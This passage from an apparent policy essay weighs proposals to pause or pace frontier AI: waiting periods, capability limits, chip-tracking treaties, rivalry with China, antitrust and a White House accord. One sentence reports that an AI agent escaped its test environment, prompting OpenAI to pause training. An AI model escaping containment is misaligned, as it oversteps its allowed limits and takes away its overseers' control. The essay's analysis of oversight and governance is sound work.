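The waits are also short relative to Amodei's aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. A 14-day wait would have to apply to 26 successive models to add up to one year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to about four. These figures assume that each wait delays progress by its full length, but a company could continue the same research with its older models. The waits may be more useful as time to test a new model before anyone relies on it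 to build the next one.

### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because its supporters could not say what they would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument implies that a pause in 2023 had little chance of producing the evidence that would have justified it.

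The 2023 letter did, however, say how the pause should be used. Laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent audits. Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, decide who was liable for harm and pay for safety research. None of this work needed a model capable of deception before it could begin. Some of it closely resembles what Amodei wants now, including outside auditing and government oversight. More than three years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, which he signed, said that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace.

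Amodei is probably right that scientists would have learned little about the agents of 2026 from technical research on the models of 2023. The letter's supporters have the better case on rules and institutions, which take years to build. But six months would not have been enough to build them, and governments could have done much of the work without a pause. Their delay since then suggests that a lack of will held them back more than a lack of time.

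His objection is also much weaker against a pause in 2026. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If so, researchers could study them for a long time without training anything more powerful. He no longer doubts that the time would be useful, so his case against a pause now has to depend on foreign rivals, lost benefits and confidence in careful development.

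### Limits that depend on a measurement

Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so their plan would slow development and might stop it at times.

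Setting a limit requires a measurement, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next word an average probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. (The average is geometric, so probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 average to 1/8.) A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

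Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores and proposed that each company promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

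Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Two companies could therefore start from models with the same loss and end up with very different systems. A company that had reached the limit could also keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss.

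Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are closer to the danger Amodei describes, but harder to compare between companies because outsiders would need access to internal records.

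Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, OpenAI is likely to find it hard to get every leading developer to agree. The end condition is at least sensible, because companies could show that they can monitor a model without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The biologists at Asilomar resumed work on a similar basis.

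### Treaties for a longer halt

People who want a longer halt usually propose a treaty. The campaign group Pause AI, for instance, mainly asks for an international pause that China would also have to agree to, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote one of the most detailed draft agreements to halt AI development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbade anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. The halt would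 last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so a small hidden cluster would not be very useful.

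Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The company would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could later repeat parts of it to confirm that the recorded training produced those snapshots, without having to watch every calculation. To cheat, a company would need chips that nobody had counted, so the scheme also depends on tracking chip sales from the factory onward.

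Better training methods are harder to control than chips. If researchers learned to get the same result with a third of the computing each year, then after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what had previously taken 27 times as much computing. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit some research on AI itself. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find forbidden research. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, and many scientists would resent it. The end condition is also vague, and a treaty without a review date could last as long as California's nuclear moratorium.

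Governments have not begun to negotiate anything so strict. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes the opening week of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, when twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human control and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but his administration took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

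Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked each country to act without waiting for a treaty. He wants governments to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, to hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement. Countries would bar companies that did not comply from their markets. The threat of losing a large market could put real pressure on a foreign company, but it could not stop a company or a military that used its most capable models only internally.

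The October letter asked for less. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the signers wanted companies to make AI security breaches public. The proposed regulator would also set industry-wide standards for containing AI systems and keep a register of serious incidents, according to the Greek news report *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Τσαϊλάρη, 2026). The register would give AI researchers some of the same kind of evidence that influenza researchers lacked when they argued about laboratory accidents.

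### China and other rivals

The most common objection is that if American companies stop, China will continue and take the lead. Supporters of a treaty reply that they want both countries to stop. This is a fair reply, but a joint halt would require China's consent and inspections that neither government has accepted. As in the model of two rival states, each country would need to trust the other, even if both would be better off pausing together.

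Others think the United States could slow down for a while on its own. The online essay *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could therefore set the pace alone. Mowshowitz, commenting on Amodei's second essay, agrees with him that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to hold China back.

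If American companies slow down to work on safety while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the extra time they gain before China catches up cannot exceed their original lead. Suppose they are eight months ahead and slow to half speed. China would catch up in 16 months, during which the Americans would make eight months of progress, so they would gain eight months for safety work. If they stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months, and the Americans would again gain eight. The extra time could exceed the lead only if the slowdown also held China back, for example because Chinese developers learn from American models.

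That explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with strict export controls. He supports three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, which would tighten controls on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The two policies partly conflict, since China may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to limit its access to chips.

### Safety research, lost benefits and sudden catch-up

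Another objection is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make such models safe. This is an argument for learning by doing, and Amodei's comparison with bacteria gives it some support. But a pause on training stronger systems still allows research on existing ones, and the 2023 letter would have left laboratories free to make current systems more reliable. However, a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones.

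A pause could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Supporters of a pause answer that people could still use existing systems and specialized medical tools. Aguirre, for example, wants AI that helps to cure diseases but opposes systems that nobody can control. Using these tools would reduce the harm from a pause, but if more general systems would find cures faster, some patients would still die because of the delay.

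A rough calculation shows how much the case for a pause depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in up to 20 million more deaths. A 0.25 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has the same expected death toll, so a one-year pause would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points.

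The worried forecasters in the 2024 study put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent, so they could easily believe that a year of safety work would reduce it enough to justify a delay. The skeptics could not, because they put the entire risk at 0.12 percent. People who also count future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk, while people who doubt that the time would be well spent would not accept any delay.

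Some critics warn that a pause could end with a dangerous jump in the size of training runs. Chips would keep improving, and companies could keep buying them while larger training runs were banned. In the early 2020s, the computing power used in the largest runs grew roughly fourfold a year. If the supply of computing power kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, the first company to resume could train a model with 16 times as much computing as the largest one before the pause. Developers would have skipped the intermediate models that might have revealed a problem while the damage was still limited.

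A pause would probably slow the growth in chip supply too, because companies pay for chips with money from investors and customers who expect better models. Governments could also raise the limit in steps when the pause ended, and the draft treaty would restrict chips and research as well as training. The objection is therefore strongest against a short pause on training alone, like the one proposed in 2023. It applies less to a slowdown, because companies would keep producing intermediate models.

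### Who gains, and who checks

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to letting Amodei design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The company was winning the race at the time, so a slower race might protect its position. It could also easily meet a legal requirement for tests and audits that it already performed. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public share sale.

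A rule can be good even if it benefits whoever proposed it. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, also responded favorably to the plan. Whether a law would help the leading companies depends on what it requires. A limit on the most capable models would restrain the leader first, while companies behind it caught up. Expensive audits would favor the leading companies, because small companies would find them harder to afford.

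The first step in Amodei's plan is for each company to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to admit supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who work in a company's offices for a fraction of its employees' pay will eventually want jobs there, and may become as ineffective as Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

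An early test of the idea partly supports both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose when Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore learned more than they would have otherwise, but they could not check the reasoning.

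Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because publishing faster ways to build AI would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. A public agency that could see the secret evidence could reduce the problem, as long as the company could not dismiss the agency. Karpf wants government enforcement for this reason, and in his second essay, Amodei also asks for the law to require evaluators.

### Slowing down alone, and the antitrust suit

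David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, answered the companies' calls for coordination by pointing out that each of them is free to slow down alone. Two of them have done so, which supports his point. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed its next model, and its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do much harm.

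But these interruptions were short, and the companies say competition prevents longer ones. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Supporters call this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against it in November 2026, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it in replies. One company's withdrawal would matter more in AI than in the earlier example of ten laboratories, because so few companies can build frontier models. If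 three companies each have a 10 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake and one withdraws, the overall chance falls from 27 percent to 19 percent.

Amodei answers that a responsible company at the front can raise standards across the industry. When job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become interested in it. But he admits that a company that is not in the lead can also have this effect, though a weaker one. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race, since its leadership speeds up everyone else.

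Companies that slow down together also risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal to hold back better products could count as one. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

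Public statements are usually weak evidence of a secret deal, and American law generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The July request to the US government would therefore be legally safer than a private pact. Separate decisions by each company would also be safer, which may be one attraction of Pachocki's suggestion that companies adopt their limits individually. But those decisions would look less independent if the companies discussed the limits with one another first.

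Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked experts about such an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would remove one obstacle to a joint slowdown. It could also protect an agreement that had more to do with profits than safety, so a government that grants one would need to see what the companies agree to.

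### The White House accord and proposed laws

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* lists its main elements as internal monitoring, outside reviews and supervision by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signers and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

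The accord includes no pause or slowdown. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei views the accord more favorably because it encourages steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed two weeks earlier. But it has no penalties, so it depends on the self-regulation that Karpf distrusts.

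Two months later, Amodei was still presenting only "an early outline" of a possible federal law. It would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development across the industry. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its law does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

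Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law replaces state ones. In 2025 some members tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing federal rules in their place, and Amodei publicly opposed them. He now wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Neither thinks liability is enough by itself, and it could not be enough for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.
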